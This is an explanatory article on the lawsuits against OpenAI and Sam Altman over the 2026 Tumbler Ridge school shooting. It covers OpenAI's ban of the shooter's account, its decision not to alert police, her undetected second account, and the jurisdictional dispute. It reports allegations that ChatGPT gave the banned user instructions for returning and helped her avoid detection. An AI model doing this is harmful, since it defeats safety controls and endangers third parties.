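# The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits against OpenAI and Sam Altman

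## What happened at Tumbler Ridge, and what did OpenAI know beforehand?

The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits are civil cases in the federal court in San Francisco against OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They concern a mass shooting on 10 February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote mountain town in northern British Columbia, Canada. The shooter was Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old resident. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months before the attack and had decided against telling the police. Families of seven people killed or injured in the attack sued on 29 April 2026 (the April suits). Thirty students and staff who were at the school sued on 2 September (the September suits), and the Province of British Columbia sued on 21 September (the province's suit).

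OpenAI admits the ban, the decision not to call the police, and the existence of a second account, which it says it missed. Journalists reported some of the details about what happened inside the company. The rest comes from the complaints that started the lawsuits, which contain allegations that no trial has yet tested.

### The attack

At about 1:20 p.m. the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which polices Tumbler Ridge, received a report of an active shooter at the town's secondary school. Local officers arrived within two minutes, while the shooting was still going on, and came under fire as they approached the building. Minutes after going in, they found two firearms and the shooter, who had apparently killed herself. They moved more than 100 students and staff to a community centre. This account comes from *Tumbler Ridge fatal shootings* (2026), which the B.C. RCMP published the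 next day.

Six people died at the school: four 12-year-olds (Abel Mwansa, Kylie Smith, Zoey Benoit and Ticaria Lampert), 13-year-old Ezekiel Schofield, and Shannda Aviugana-Durand, a 39-year-old educational assistant, according to the B.C. RCMP's *RCMP publicly confirm victims of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Before going to the school, the shooter had killed her mother, Jennifer Jacobs, 39, and her half-brother, Emmett Jacobs, 11, at home. Search-warrant applications, which news organisations went to court to obtain, partly describe how police learned of the deaths at the house. One caller reported that a driver had left the house erratically, hit a snowbank and carried on in a damaged SUV. Police also received a report of two bodies in the house, with shotgun shells on the floor, according to CTV News' *Unsealed Tumbler Ridge documents highlight police response, investigation* (2026).

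That makes eight victims, or nine dead with the shooter. Reports that give nine, such as CFJC Today's *Eby says it looks like OpenAI could have prevented ‘horrific’ Tumbler Ridge* (2026), count her. Police also gave a wrong count on the first night. The B.C. RCMP's *Police Emergency Alert incident in Tumbler Ridge cancelled* (2026) reported nine victims, not counting the shooter: six dead inside the school, two at the house, and one who had died on the way to hospital. The victim reported to have died on the way to hospital was in fact alive. The next day police corrected the toll, which was still nine but now "including the shooter".

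The number of wounded is much less certain. The Associated Press put it at 25 in October and at 27 in December, the latter in ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026). Police flew two badly injured survivors, aged 12 and 19, to hospital and sent about 25 other people to the local clinic. The figure of 27 is probably the sum of these two groups. But police said on 11 February that medical staff had found no discernible physical injuries in the people at the clinic, and two days later the B.C. RCMP's *Investigative update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) referred to "the two surviving victims". The 12-year-old, Maya Gebala, is the subject of one of the April suits.

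Police said at first that they believed the shooter had acted alone. But on 6 October 2026, US prosecutors announced a charge of conspiracy to commit murder in a foreign country against a 30-year-old from Bellingham, Washington. They allege that the defendant was in contact with the shooter for at least six months before the attack, gave her tactical advice and money, and offered to livestream the killings (Bellisle, 2026, *Washington resident conspired with Canadian school shooter before attack, officials say*). That case is also unproven. According to the B.C. RCMP's *Statement on Tumbler Ridge criminal investigation* (2026), in July the force was still analysing devices and online accounts and had not ruled out charges of its own, and a coroner's inquest (a public hearing into the deaths) was still to come.

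### June 2025: the flag, the review and the ban

The firmest evidence of what OpenAI did is a letter that its vice president of global policy sent to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, on 26 February 2026 (O'Leary, 2026). The company admits the following steps in the letter, so they are not in dispute. In June 2025, an automated system flagged an account belonging to the shooter (the first account). OpenAI's staff then reviewed whether the user had broken the company's usage policies and whether the account warranted a referral, meaning a report to the police. They found that the user had broken the policies, but OpenAI decided that what it could see did not meet its threshold for a referral. It banned the account and made no referral.

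It is less clear what the automated system reacted to. OpenAI told reporters that it scans for misuse, including the possible furthering of violent activities, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the shooter had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (Brumfiel, 2026) quotes a more specific allegation from the complaint for Maya Gebala, that the system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". The word "planning" matters because OpenAI defends its decision by saying that it saw no planning of a sufficiently serious kind. However, the phrase reads like the name of a filter category.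 If it is one, it would also cover users who wrote about guns without planning anything, and the flag alone would be little evidence that this user was planning violence.

The Journal reported that about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. Accounts of that report differ on who made the decision. According to The Decoder, management decided against it, while according to Fortune (2026), the employees debated it and decided against it themselves. OpenAI confirmed in an email to reporters on 21 February that it had considered alerting the authorities. The email appears in the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

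The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team, which reviews flagged accounts, concluded that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP, but that people higher up overruled it. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports this allegation and OpenAI's response that the plaintiffs have the internal decision-making wrong. The plaintiffs make the claim about which executives made the decision "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but does not know at first hand.

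OpenAI admits that it decided not to call the police. Its reviewers reportedly debated the question beforehand, and its specialists allegedly recommended calling. Refusing that recommendation would put the company in a different position from choosing privacy when its reviewers were divided.

### The threshold

OpenAI said in February 2026 that it refers a user to the police when a case involves what The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) worded as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company said that in June 2025 it had not identified credible or imminent planning. O'Leary's letter uses the phrase "credible and imminent planning".

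Under the rule, a case must be both credible, meaning the person means it and could do it, and imminent, meaning it will happen soon. A case would fail on imminence if someone wrote in earnest about killing people but gave no sign of when, and on credibility if someone set a massacre tomorrow morning in what looks like a short story. O'Leary said the first account fell short, but did not say which condition it failed or on what evidence.

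That omission affects how to read the plaintiffs' allegation. They say the investigations team used the words "credible threat", which address only one half of the rule. OpenAI could in principle accept that description and still maintain that it applied its own threshold correctly, because nothing in June 2025, eight months before the attack, pointed to violence soon. It would be harder for the company to show that a threshold that lets such a case through was reasonable.

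O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI had brought in mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months ago" and had loosened its criteria for referring accounts to law enforcement, because a user may never discuss the "target, means, and timing" of an attack in a chat. This implies that reviewers had been looking for those details, though O'Leary did not say so. Under the new criteria, the company "would refer the account banned in June 2025 to law enforcement" if it found the account now. This is the letter's most important concession, because by the standard OpenAI now thinks right, what its staff had seen in June 2025 was enough for a referral. It does not mean that they misapplied the standard of the time, and O'Leary attributed the change to what the company had learned since.

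The letter went out sixteen days after the shooting, so a change made "several months" earlier came before the attack. OpenAI therefore seems to have had looser criteria while the shooter was still alive, and to have had a record of an account that would have met them. O'Leary wrote about what would happen if the account "were discovered today", but did not mention any attempt to review accounts banned under the old rule.

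### The second account

After OpenAI banned the shooter's account, she opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI admits this, and admits that its system for catching banned users who return failed to catch her. It says it found the second account only after police publicly named her on 11 February, and that it then passed the account on to law enforcement. The second account's existence became public on 26 February through O'Leary's letter, which CP24 (2026), a Toronto news channel, reported the same day.

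The plaintiffs allege, quoting chat logs, that the shooter discussed mass murder with ChatGPT on the second account for several months, and they fault OpenAI for not acting on it. OpenAI says it knew only about the first account before the attack. If that is true, the complaint about the second account concerns what the company should have noticed. Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to check. O'Leary promised better detection of returning users and a periodic review of the thresholds at which the automated systems flag an account, but did not say whether those systems had ever flagged the second one.

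### How it came out

According to CFJC Today, a British Columbia minister met OpenAI representatives at about 1:30 p.m. on the day of the shooting, and an aide to Premier David Eby met them the next day. The meetings were about regulation and a possible OpenAI office in the province. On 12 February the company asked the aide how to reach the RCMP. In a statement carried by Global News, the province complained that OpenAI "did not inform any member of government" that it might hold evidence.

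Little can be inferred from the first meeting, because it began about ten minutes after police received the report of an active shooter, and a day before anyone named the shooter. The second looks worse because it took place a couple of hours after the RCMP had released her name, but the people in the room may well not have known what was in OpenAI's files. CTV News found in the unsealed documents that the US Federal Bureau of Investigation told the RCMP on 15 February that OpenAI had located two accounts it believed were the shooter's. On 6 March the RCMP applied for a court order requiring OpenAI to hand over subscriber information for both.

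The public first learned of the flagged account and the staff debate on Friday 20 February, ten days after the attack, when the Wall Street Journal reported on them. OpenAI then confirmed the ban and explained its threshold. It stressed that its employees had voluntarily contacted the RCMP after the shooting, and the RCMP confirmed that OpenAI had been in touch. Eby called the reports "profoundly disturbing" in a statement from the Government of British Columbia (2026) and said police were seeking orders to preserve any evidence held by technology companies. Four federal ministers and a parliamentary secretary questioned OpenAI in Ottawa on 24 February, and O'Leary's letter followed two days later. OpenAI therefore told investigators about the accounts before it told the public. It explained its June 2025 decision publicly only after the newspaper report, and disclosed the second account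 under pressure from the Canadian government. In April, shortly before the first suits, Altman apologised to the town for the failure to alert police.

### The stages of a US civil case

A civil case in a US federal court starts with a complaint. The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case early. When the motion argues that the claims fail in law, the judge takes the alleged facts as true, so a win for the plaintiffs at this stage does not prove those facts. A motion can also argue that the case belongs in another court. OpenAI has made that argument and asked the judge to send the suits to Canada, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). Plaintiffs may amend their complaint, as these did on 8 December 2026. If a case survives, it moves to discovery, in which the two sides exchange documents and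 question witnesses under oath. The internal messages of June 2025 would come out at that stage. Most cases settle or end in a ruling by the judge before trial. In the rest, a jury usually decides which version of the facts is more likely true.

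## Who is suing, and what do they ask for?

OpenAI and Altman face 38 lawsuits over the shooting: the seven April suits, the thirty September suits and the province's suit. None is a class action, in which one person sues on behalf of a group, so each plaintiff has to prove their own losses and can settle separately. But the suits share most of their facts, and Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley has all of them. If she decides that OpenAI had no duty to warn anyone, the negligence claims in all of them could fail.

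### The April suits

Six of the seven April suits are for the families of the six people killed at the school, and the seventh is for Maya Gebala, who survived. Tumbler Ridge Lines' *Families of shooting victims file suit* and the Colorado television station KRDO gave this list. Global News counted five murder victims and two injured people, which seems to be a mistake. No April suit concerns the shooter's mother and half-brother, who died at home.

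Maya's family had already sued OpenAI in a Canadian court in March. The San Francisco suit, *M.G. v. Altman* (3:26-cv-03704), replaces that case. Its title uses Maya's initials because federal court rules require the parties to refer to a child that way.

The lead lawyer is Jay Edelson. His American firm, Edelson PC, also represents the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. Edelson PC works with a Vancouver firm, Rice Parsons Leoni & Elliott, whose lawyer John Rice speaks for the families.

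The defendants are Altman and three parts of OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit business. "PBC" stands for public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. OpenAI OpCo is the operating company that provides ChatGPT.

OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, after it had banned the first account and before the attack. The company was therefore organised differently when staff discussed calling the police than it was on the day of the shooting. By suing at every level, the plaintiffs avoid having to guess which entity was responsible for the June 2025 decision, or which would have to pay. Their claims against Altman, however, require them to connect him personally to what happened.

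### The claims

Each count in a complaint is a separate legal ground for holding the defendant liable, so a plaintiff can lose on one count and win on another. Edelson's own summary of the April suits (2026) includes these kinds of claim.

| Claim | What the plaintiffs would have to prove | Who can bring it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | OpenAI owed the victims a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused their harm | Maya Gebala and the families of the dead |
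| Product liability | ChatGPT was defective and the defect caused the harm; under strict product liability, carelessness does not matter | Maya Gebala and the families of the dead |
| Aiding and abetting | OpenAI knew the shooter was going to do wrong and gave her substantial help | Maya Gebala and the families of the dead |
| Wrongful death | Somebody's wrongful act caused a death, and close relatives suffered a loss as a result | Only the families of the dead |

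The first three claims are alternative accounts of what OpenAI did wrong. Negligence can cover the failure to call the police. Product liability is about how the company built ChatGPT, and would not depend on what any employee knew about this user. Aiding and abetting is the most serious accusation of the three and requires OpenAI to have known the most.

A wrongful death claim lets relatives sue over a death, and it needs an underlying wrong, such as negligence or a defective product. This claim is the main difference between Maya's case and a death case such as *Stacey* (3:26-cv-03701). Maya can claim for her own injuries, including medical treatment, future care, lost earnings and pain. Under California law, relatives suing for wrongful death can claim for the financial support and companionship they have lost, but not for their grief. When the victim is a 12-year-old, there is little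 lost financial support, so most of the claim is for lost companionship. The victim's estate can also pursue claims that the victim could have brought while alive, which lawyers call a survival action.

Maya's case could be worth more money than any of the cases over a death. Edelson describes her injuries as catastrophic, and lifelong care is often the largest part of a damages award. This assumes that California law applies, since Canadian law has different rules on what relatives can recover.

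### Money and court orders

The April plaintiffs have not put a figure on the damages they want. That is normal at this stage, since a jury would set the amount after hearing evidence about each victim. They also want a court order that would change how OpenAI runs ChatGPT. According to KRDO, it would require the company to:

- stop users it has banned for discussing violence from opening new accounts;
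- notify law enforcement when its internal systems flag a risk of real-world harm;
- submit to independent monitoring;
- make other changes to ChatGPT's design and safety features.

The first demand responds to the shooter's second account. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI not only missed her return to ChatGPT after the ban but also gave her instructions for getting back on. OpenAI has since promised the Canadian government in a letter that it will better detect returning users, so a court order may differ mainly in being enforceable.

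The demand about law enforcement could go much further than anything OpenAI has promised, depending on what "flag" means. If it includes flags from the automated system, OpenAI would have to report people its human reviewers would have cleared, including novelists and worried relatives. If it covers only cases where a reviewer has found a real risk, the order would be much closer to the looser criteria OpenAI says it now uses.

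The plaintiffs may have trouble getting any such order from a federal judge, even if they win damages. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the US Supreme Court ruled that a man whom police officers had choked during a traffic stop could not get an order restricting chokeholds, because he had not shown that the police were likely to choke him again. He could still sue for money. OpenAI could similarly argue that the shooting does not show that another ChatGPT user is likely to attack these plaintiffs. A settlement could avoid this problem, since OpenAI can agree to terms that a judge might not be able to impose.

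### The failed mediation

An attempt at mediation, in which a neutral person helps the two sides negotiate but cannot impose a result, failed before the September suits. On 3 September, in The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), Premier David Eby said OpenAI was to blame for the new suits because it had walked away from mediation. He called its withdrawal inexcusable and disgraceful. He said his government fully supported the plaintiffs and intended to join the litigation itself, provided that this did not get in the way of the families.

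OpenAI commented on the September suits in more general terms. Bond reported that the company said it had been approaching the litigation with respect for the legal process and for the victims and their families, and would "continue to engage in good faith with that process". This does not contradict Eby, because a company can leave mediation and still behave properly in court.

Eby's explanation of the timing is plausible, since people negotiating a settlement often hold back new suits. His judgment of OpenAI's conduct is harder to assess. Mediation offers are normally confidential, and without them an outsider cannot tell whether the company refused to bargain or thought the price was too high. Eby was also not a neutral observer, as his government sued OpenAI less than three weeks later.

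### The September suits

The thirty new plaintiffs include teachers, students and a principal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). Chiang (2026) reported in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* that Rice's firm announced the suits. The plaintiffs filed them in the same court as the April suits.

Reports differ on how strong the plaintiffs' allegations are. The New York Times (2026) reported that the survivors contend OpenAI should have told the police when it shut down the shooter's first account. The Straits Times reported a stronger allegation, that OpenAI knew the shooter was planning the attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities. To prove the stronger allegation, the plaintiffs would need to show that someone at OpenAI knew about an attack on this school eight months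 ahead, not only that the chats of June 2025 called for a warning. The plaintiffs also say that an OpenAI executive, Chris Lehane, controlled the decision, though OpenAI flatly denies that he was involved, according to Claims Journal (2026).

The police confirmed few wounded survivors, so most of these plaintiffs probably have no physical injuries. The suits are therefore likely to depend mainly on psychological harm, which courts treat more cautiously than physical injury.

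California law offers two main routes to damages for emotional distress caused by negligence. Bystanders who witness an injury to someone else can claim only if the victim is a close relative, under *Thing v. La Chusa*, a 1989 decision of the state's supreme court. That would exclude a teacher who saw a pupil shot. People can also claim if the defendant owed a duty directly to them. This looks like the better argument for most of the September plaintiffs, since the shooter put them in danger too. But the court would have to accept that OpenAI owed a duty to everyone in the building, even though the company may not have known which building was at risk.

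### The province's suit

Attorney General Niki Sharma announced British Columbia's own suit on 21 September (Mall, 2026, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*). According to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*, the province makes the same central allegation as the families, that OpenAI's leadership rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police. Corley has since called the plaintiffs in this suit the "British Columbia entities", so at least one other public body appears to be suing alongside the province.

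The province wants OpenAI to cover what the shooting has cost the public, including a replacement for the school and mental health care. Both items raise a difficulty that the families do not face, because American courts have often refused to let governments charge a wrongdoer for ordinary public services. These courts reason that taxpayers fund such services so that they are available in an emergency. The federal appeals court that covers California took this view in *City of Flagstaff v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Railway* (1983), when an Arizona city tried to recover the cost of its response to a train derailment.

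The province may be better off seeking health care costs under British Columbia's Health Care Costs Recovery Act, which allows the government to sue wrongdoers for the cost of treating people they injure. The cost of the new school is harder to recover under either system. Gunfire does not usually make a building unusable, and OpenAI could argue that replacing the school was a humane political choice rather than a loss the company caused.

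### The amended complaints and OpenAI's motions

The plaintiffs and the province have since amended their complaints. The amended versions replace the originals, so OpenAI has to answer those. They quote the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenAI asked the court to keep those passages secret. By 3 December the requests had been pending for more than a month, so at least some of the documents were probably filed by early November.

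In September, OpenAI argued that the cases belong in British Columbia. It later argued that the claims fail in law, mainly because it had no duty to warn the police. The order in which Corley takes these arguments matters because a federal judge can send a case to another country without deciding whether the claims have merit. If she accepts the first argument, an American court may never rule on whether OpenAI should have warned anyone.

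Reports conflict on when OpenAI made the second argument. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) dates it to 7 December. But *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI had filed the motion weeks earlier and that a version with fewer redactions became public on 7 December. IT之家's account is more specific and could explain why Bot Mutiny gave the later date.

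The main filings and rulings up to 8 December 2026 are:

- March 2026: Maya Gebala's family sues OpenAI in Canada.
- 29 April: Edelson files the seven April suits in San Francisco.
- 2 September: the thirty September plaintiffs sue, bringing the total to 37 claims, by the count in Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.
- Mid-September: OpenAI asks the court to dismiss the cases, with its lawyers arguing that any legal action should take place in British Columbia, as Proctor (2026), in *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, reported on 17 September. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, put the number of motions in the dozens.
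- 21 September: British Columbia sues.
- Autumn: the plaintiffs submit amended complaints and oppose the move to Canada. OpenAI files its motion arguing that the claims fail in law.
- 3 December: Corley refuses to keep the quoted chats sealed, apart from narrow redactions. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported the order two days later.
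- 7 December: the less redacted version of OpenAI's motion becomes public.
- 8 December: the date Corley set for the plaintiffs to file the amended complaints publicly, along with their arguments against moving the cases.

Corley's order postponed a decision on the complete chat logs, which are an exhibit to the province's complaint. She gave the two sides until 10 December to discuss what should stay secret, and until 17 December to file a joint request covering any remaining material.

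## Why are Canadian families suing in California?

The plaintiffs can sue in San Francisco because OpenAI has its headquarters there. They prefer to sue there because an American jury could award them far more money than a Canadian court could. OpenAI has asked Corley to dismiss the cases under *forum non conveniens*, a rule that lets a court decline a case when a court elsewhere is much better placed to hear it. No outlet had reported a ruling on that request by 8 December 2026.

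### The federal court's power to hear the cases

Federal courts can hear only certain kinds of cases. Negligence and wrongful death are matters of state law, so the families need a separate ground for suing in federal court. They rely on 28 U.S.C. § 1332(a)(2), which covers disputes worth more than $75,000 between citizens of a US state and citizens of a foreign country. The families qualify as foreign citizens because they are Canadian. OpenAI is a citizen of both Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Altman is a citizen of the state where he permanently lives.

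This ground could fail in two ways. First, OpenAI OpCo is a limited liability company, so it takes the citizenship of its owners. A foreign owner would put foreigners on both sides, which the statute does not cover. This has probably not been a problem since the 2025 restructuring, because outside investors now hold shares in a corporation, whose shareholders' nationality does not matter. Second, a plaintiff could be American. A US citizen who has settled in Canada is neither a citizen of a US state nor a foreigner, so an American teacher living in Tumbler Ridge could not use this route. The other plaintiffs could still continue, because each has a separate suit.

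The province relies on § 1332(a)(4), which covers suits by foreign states against American citizens. The definition of a foreign state includes its political subdivisions, such as provinces.

### What the plaintiffs stand to gain

The families' Vancouver lawyer, John Rice, explained the choice of California in an interview with Mach (2026), *Broader remedies, no caps on damages*, saying that what Canadians can recover at home is "massively dwarfed by the opportunity for damages available in California".

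Maya Gebala's family dropped a suit in the Supreme Court of British Columbia, the province's main trial court, in favour of suing in San Francisco. Maya, her mother and her sister had filed the British Columbia suit on 9 March 2026, alleging that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" that the shooter was using ChatGPT to plan a mass casualty event, according to The Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026).

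The gap is widest for the parents of the dead children. British Columbia's Family Compensation Act aims to restore relatives to the financial position they would have had without the death. This works fairly well for the family of a breadwinner, but a 12-year-old supports nobody, and Rice told Mach that there is "almost nothing" for parents to recover, not even the lost companionship that California law covers. energeticcity.ca's *Tumbler Ridge, B.C., families sue Altman and OpenAI over shooting* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs' law firm also said the children's estates could not claim damages from OpenAI in British Columbia. That slightly overstates the rule, because an estate there can continue a dead person's claim. But it can't recover damages for pain and suffering or for earnings after death, so very little is left to claim in these cases.

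Maya survived, so the Act does not affect her claim, but a national limit on damages for pain and suffering does. The Supreme Court of Canada created the limit in *Andrews v. Grand & Toy Alberta Ltd.* (1978), a case about a 21-year-old left quadriplegic by a traffic accident. The judges reasoned that no sum could make up for such an injury, that any figure was therefore partly arbitrary, and that Canada should avoid the very large awards then appearing in the United States. They capped these damages at C$100,000 except in unusual cases. Adjusted for inflation, the cap was about C$475,000 in July 2026, according to Mach. California has no such limit outside medical malpractice.

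The *Andrews* limit does not apply to the cost of future care or to lost earnings, which Canadian courts award in full. For Maya, a child with a catastrophic brain injury, those could come to many millions of dollars. Suing in California would add to her claim mainly through punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, and a higher award for pain and suffering.

Rice's firm puts the largest punitive award in Canadian history at C$1.5 million. That figure seems to leave out Quebec, where a judge in 2015 ordered tobacco companies to pay C$131 million in punitive damages to a class of addicted smokers. But Quebec has its own civil law, and awards in the other provinces have been small. Rice told Mach that even ten times that C$1.5 million would be only C$15 million, while OpenAI had raised more than $100 billion in its latest funding round.

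The families are unlikely to win the billions of dollars that some American punitive awards have reached. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. California also requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and a company pays punitive damages only if someone senior took part in the wrong or approved it. A large sum could therefore depend on the allegation that OpenAI's leaders overruled the investigations team. California does not generally allow punitive damages in a wrongful death claim, so the bereaved families would have to seek them through the victims' estates, which usually works only if the victim lived for at least a short time after being hurt. Maya survived, so this restriction does not affect her claim.

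Procedure also favours suing in California. The US Constitution gives the plaintiffs a right to a jury. Civil jury trials are uncommon in British Columbia, and a judge can refuse one when the evidence is too complicated. Plaintiffs in a US federal case can normally question up to ten witnesses under oath before trial, while British Columbia's rules normally allow them to question only one representative of a company. That matters in a dispute over what about a dozen employees said to each other in June 2025. The losing party in Canada also usually pays part of the winner's legal costs, which would be frightening for a family suing OpenAI. In the United States, each side normally pays its own.

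The province seems to have already benefited from American procedure. On the day it sued, Attorney General Niki Sharma said that OpenAI had refused the government's request for the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). By December the complete logs were an exhibit to the province's complaint, and the province probably got them through the litigation.

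### The test for sending a case abroad

The leading case on forum non conveniens is *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1981. A small plane had crashed in Scotland, killing the pilot and five passengers, all Scottish. A representative of the passengers' estates sued the American manufacturers of the plane and its propeller in the United States, and admitted doing so because American law was more generous. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to dismiss the case so it could be heard in Scotland.

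A judge applying *Piper* works through these steps:

1. Check that an adequate court exists elsewhere. The defendant must be open to suit there, and the court must be able to give some remedy.
2. Decide how much respect to give the plaintiff's choice. A plaintiff who sues at home gets a lot, because home is presumably convenient. A foreign plaintiff gets less.
3. Weigh the private factors, which concern the practical side of a trial: where the witnesses and documents are, whether the court can compel reluctant witnesses to testify, and what it would all cost.
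4. Weigh the public factors: which community has the greater interest in the dispute, whose law applies, and whether local jurors should have to sit through it.

The defendant has to show that the balance clearly favours the other court. The plaintiffs would win less money there, but under *Piper*, a change to less favourable law carries much weight only when the remedy abroad is so poor that it amounts to no remedy.

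MLex reported OpenAI's motion on 2 September 2026, the day the thirty September plaintiffs sued, so the original motion probably concerned the April suits. The dozens of motions that followed by mid-September probably extended it to the new suits.

### Is British Columbia's court adequate?

OpenAI should win this step in Maya Gebala's case. Her family chose the British Columbia court in March, and that court could award her millions of dollars for her care.

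The parents of the dead children have a better argument, since a right to sue for almost nothing comes close to *Piper*'s "no remedy at all". But the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, does not require much of a foreign remedy. In *Lueck v. Sundstrand* (2001), survivors and relatives of people on a plane that crashed in New Zealand sued American manufacturers in Arizona. New Zealand pays injured people from a public scheme instead of letting them sue for compensation, and the Ninth Circuit held that this was adequate. By that standard, a right to sue for poor damages over a child's death is probably adequate too.

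OpenAI must also be open to suit in British Columbia. The Vancouver lawyer Kyla Lee considers that unsettled, writing in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* that no Canadian court has decided whether a California company can be sued in Canada over a decision made in California. Defendants usually deal with this by promising to accept the foreign court's authority, and American judges often make dismissal depend on that promise. Corley could also require OpenAI to give up any argument that the families refiled too late, and to hand over its internal documents in Canada.

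### The weight of the families' choice

The families are foreign, so their choice of court counts for less than a Californian's would. Rice's interview makes it hard for them to deny that they chose California for the money. But the plaintiffs in *Piper* did the same, and defendants ask for a foreign court to pay less.

The families can answer that OpenAI is being sued near its own offices. The Ninth Circuit took a similar point seriously in *Carijano v. Occidental Petroleum* (2011), in which Indigenous Peruvians sued a Los Angeles oil company over pollution in the Amazon. The court reversed a decision to send the case to Peru, finding that the trial judge had given too little weight to the company's ties to California and to the state's interest in giving people harmed by its companies somewhere to sue. But a California environmental group was also a plaintiff in *Carijano*, and no Californian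 is suing over Tumbler Ridge, which helps OpenAI.

California courts do grant these motions. In 2020 a judge in the same federal district dismissed *Cinematix v. Einthusan*, a film-streaming dispute, on this ground (CounselStack, 2020). But the defendants in that case also argued that the court had no authority over them, which a company headquartered in San Francisco could not seriously argue.

The facts of *Fox Factory v. Superior Court* (2017) are closer. A British Columbia resident crashed a mountain bike in Canada and sued the California company that had made some of its parts. According to Justia's *Fox Factory, Inc. v. Superior Court*, a California appeals court told the trial judge to reconsider refusing to send the case to British Columbia. The appeals court applied the state courts' version of the rule, which does not bind Corley. The cyclist was also suing other defendants in Vancouver,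 so keeping the California case meant two trials over one accident. OpenAI cannot point to a parallel suit like that because the Gebala family withdrew its first one.

### Witnesses and documents

OpenAI's motion argues that most of the evidence about the causes of the attack is in British Columbia, beyond the reach of a California subpoena. According to MLex, the witnesses OpenAI has in mind are victims, police officers, mental-health providers and school officials. A US court cannot order a Canadian police officer to testify in San Francisco. It can ask a Canadian court to have the officer questioned in Canada, which usually works but takes time, and the jury would see a recording or transcript instead of a live witness.

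A trial in Canada would have a similar problem with witnesses in California. The members of the investigations team, the executives who allegedly overruled them, and the engineers who built ChatGPT are mostly there, or were in 2025. OpenAI can promise to bring its current employees to Canada, but not people who have left, who may be the most useful witnesses to an internal disagreement.

The witnesses in British Columbia matter more if the trial is mainly about why an 18-year-old attacked a school and who else could have stopped her, because most of that evidence is there. If it is mainly about OpenAI's decision in June 2025 and the design of its product, most of the evidence is in San Francisco. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI wanted the plaintiffs' briefs opposing the motion sealed too. This suggests that the plaintiffs are using the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT to argue that the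 cases are about the product.

OpenAI also told the court that evidence would be easier to compel in British Columbia. The plaintiffs could respond that the company is resisting a demand for evidence there. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported that in October the company asked a British Columbia court to review the provincial privacy commissioner's demand for documents, made as part of an investigation into the shooting. OpenAI is entitled to seek that review, which may depend on the limits of the commissioner's powers.

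OpenAI has a stronger argument, one that also helped the manufacturers in *Piper*. They wanted to bring the pilot's estate and the charter company into the case, but could do so only in Scotland. OpenAI might likewise want to blame Canadian public bodies, which are largely immune from suit in American courts over injuries that happened in Canada.

### Whose dispute is it?

OpenAI argues that the shooting "implicates British Columbian institutions, law, and public policy", including policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. It says the province's interest "far outweighs" California's general interest in regulating companies headquartered there, according to Weichel. It also warns that the lawsuits will overlap with Canada's examination of its own institutions.

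The provincial coroner's inquest will look at the role of AI, how the shooter got her weapons, and mental-health services in remote areas, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*. An inquest cannot find anyone legally responsible or award compensation, so it would not replace the lawsuits. It would examine some of the same evidence whether the lawsuits went ahead in San Francisco or Vancouver.

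Nineteen days after MLex reported the motion, the province also sued in San Francisco. This weakened OpenAI's argument about British Columbia's interests, because the government responsible for many of the institutions on OpenAI's list had itself chosen to sue in California. When reporters asked why, Sharma said that the decision not to report the shooter was made in the United States.

The province's suit also makes evidence easier to obtain. As a plaintiff, the province has to produce its relevant documents and officials, and Corley can penalise it if it does not. OpenAI can also bring related counterclaims against it, because a foreign government that sues in a US court gives up its immunity from them. The RCMP is a federal force, though, so the province does not control its files.

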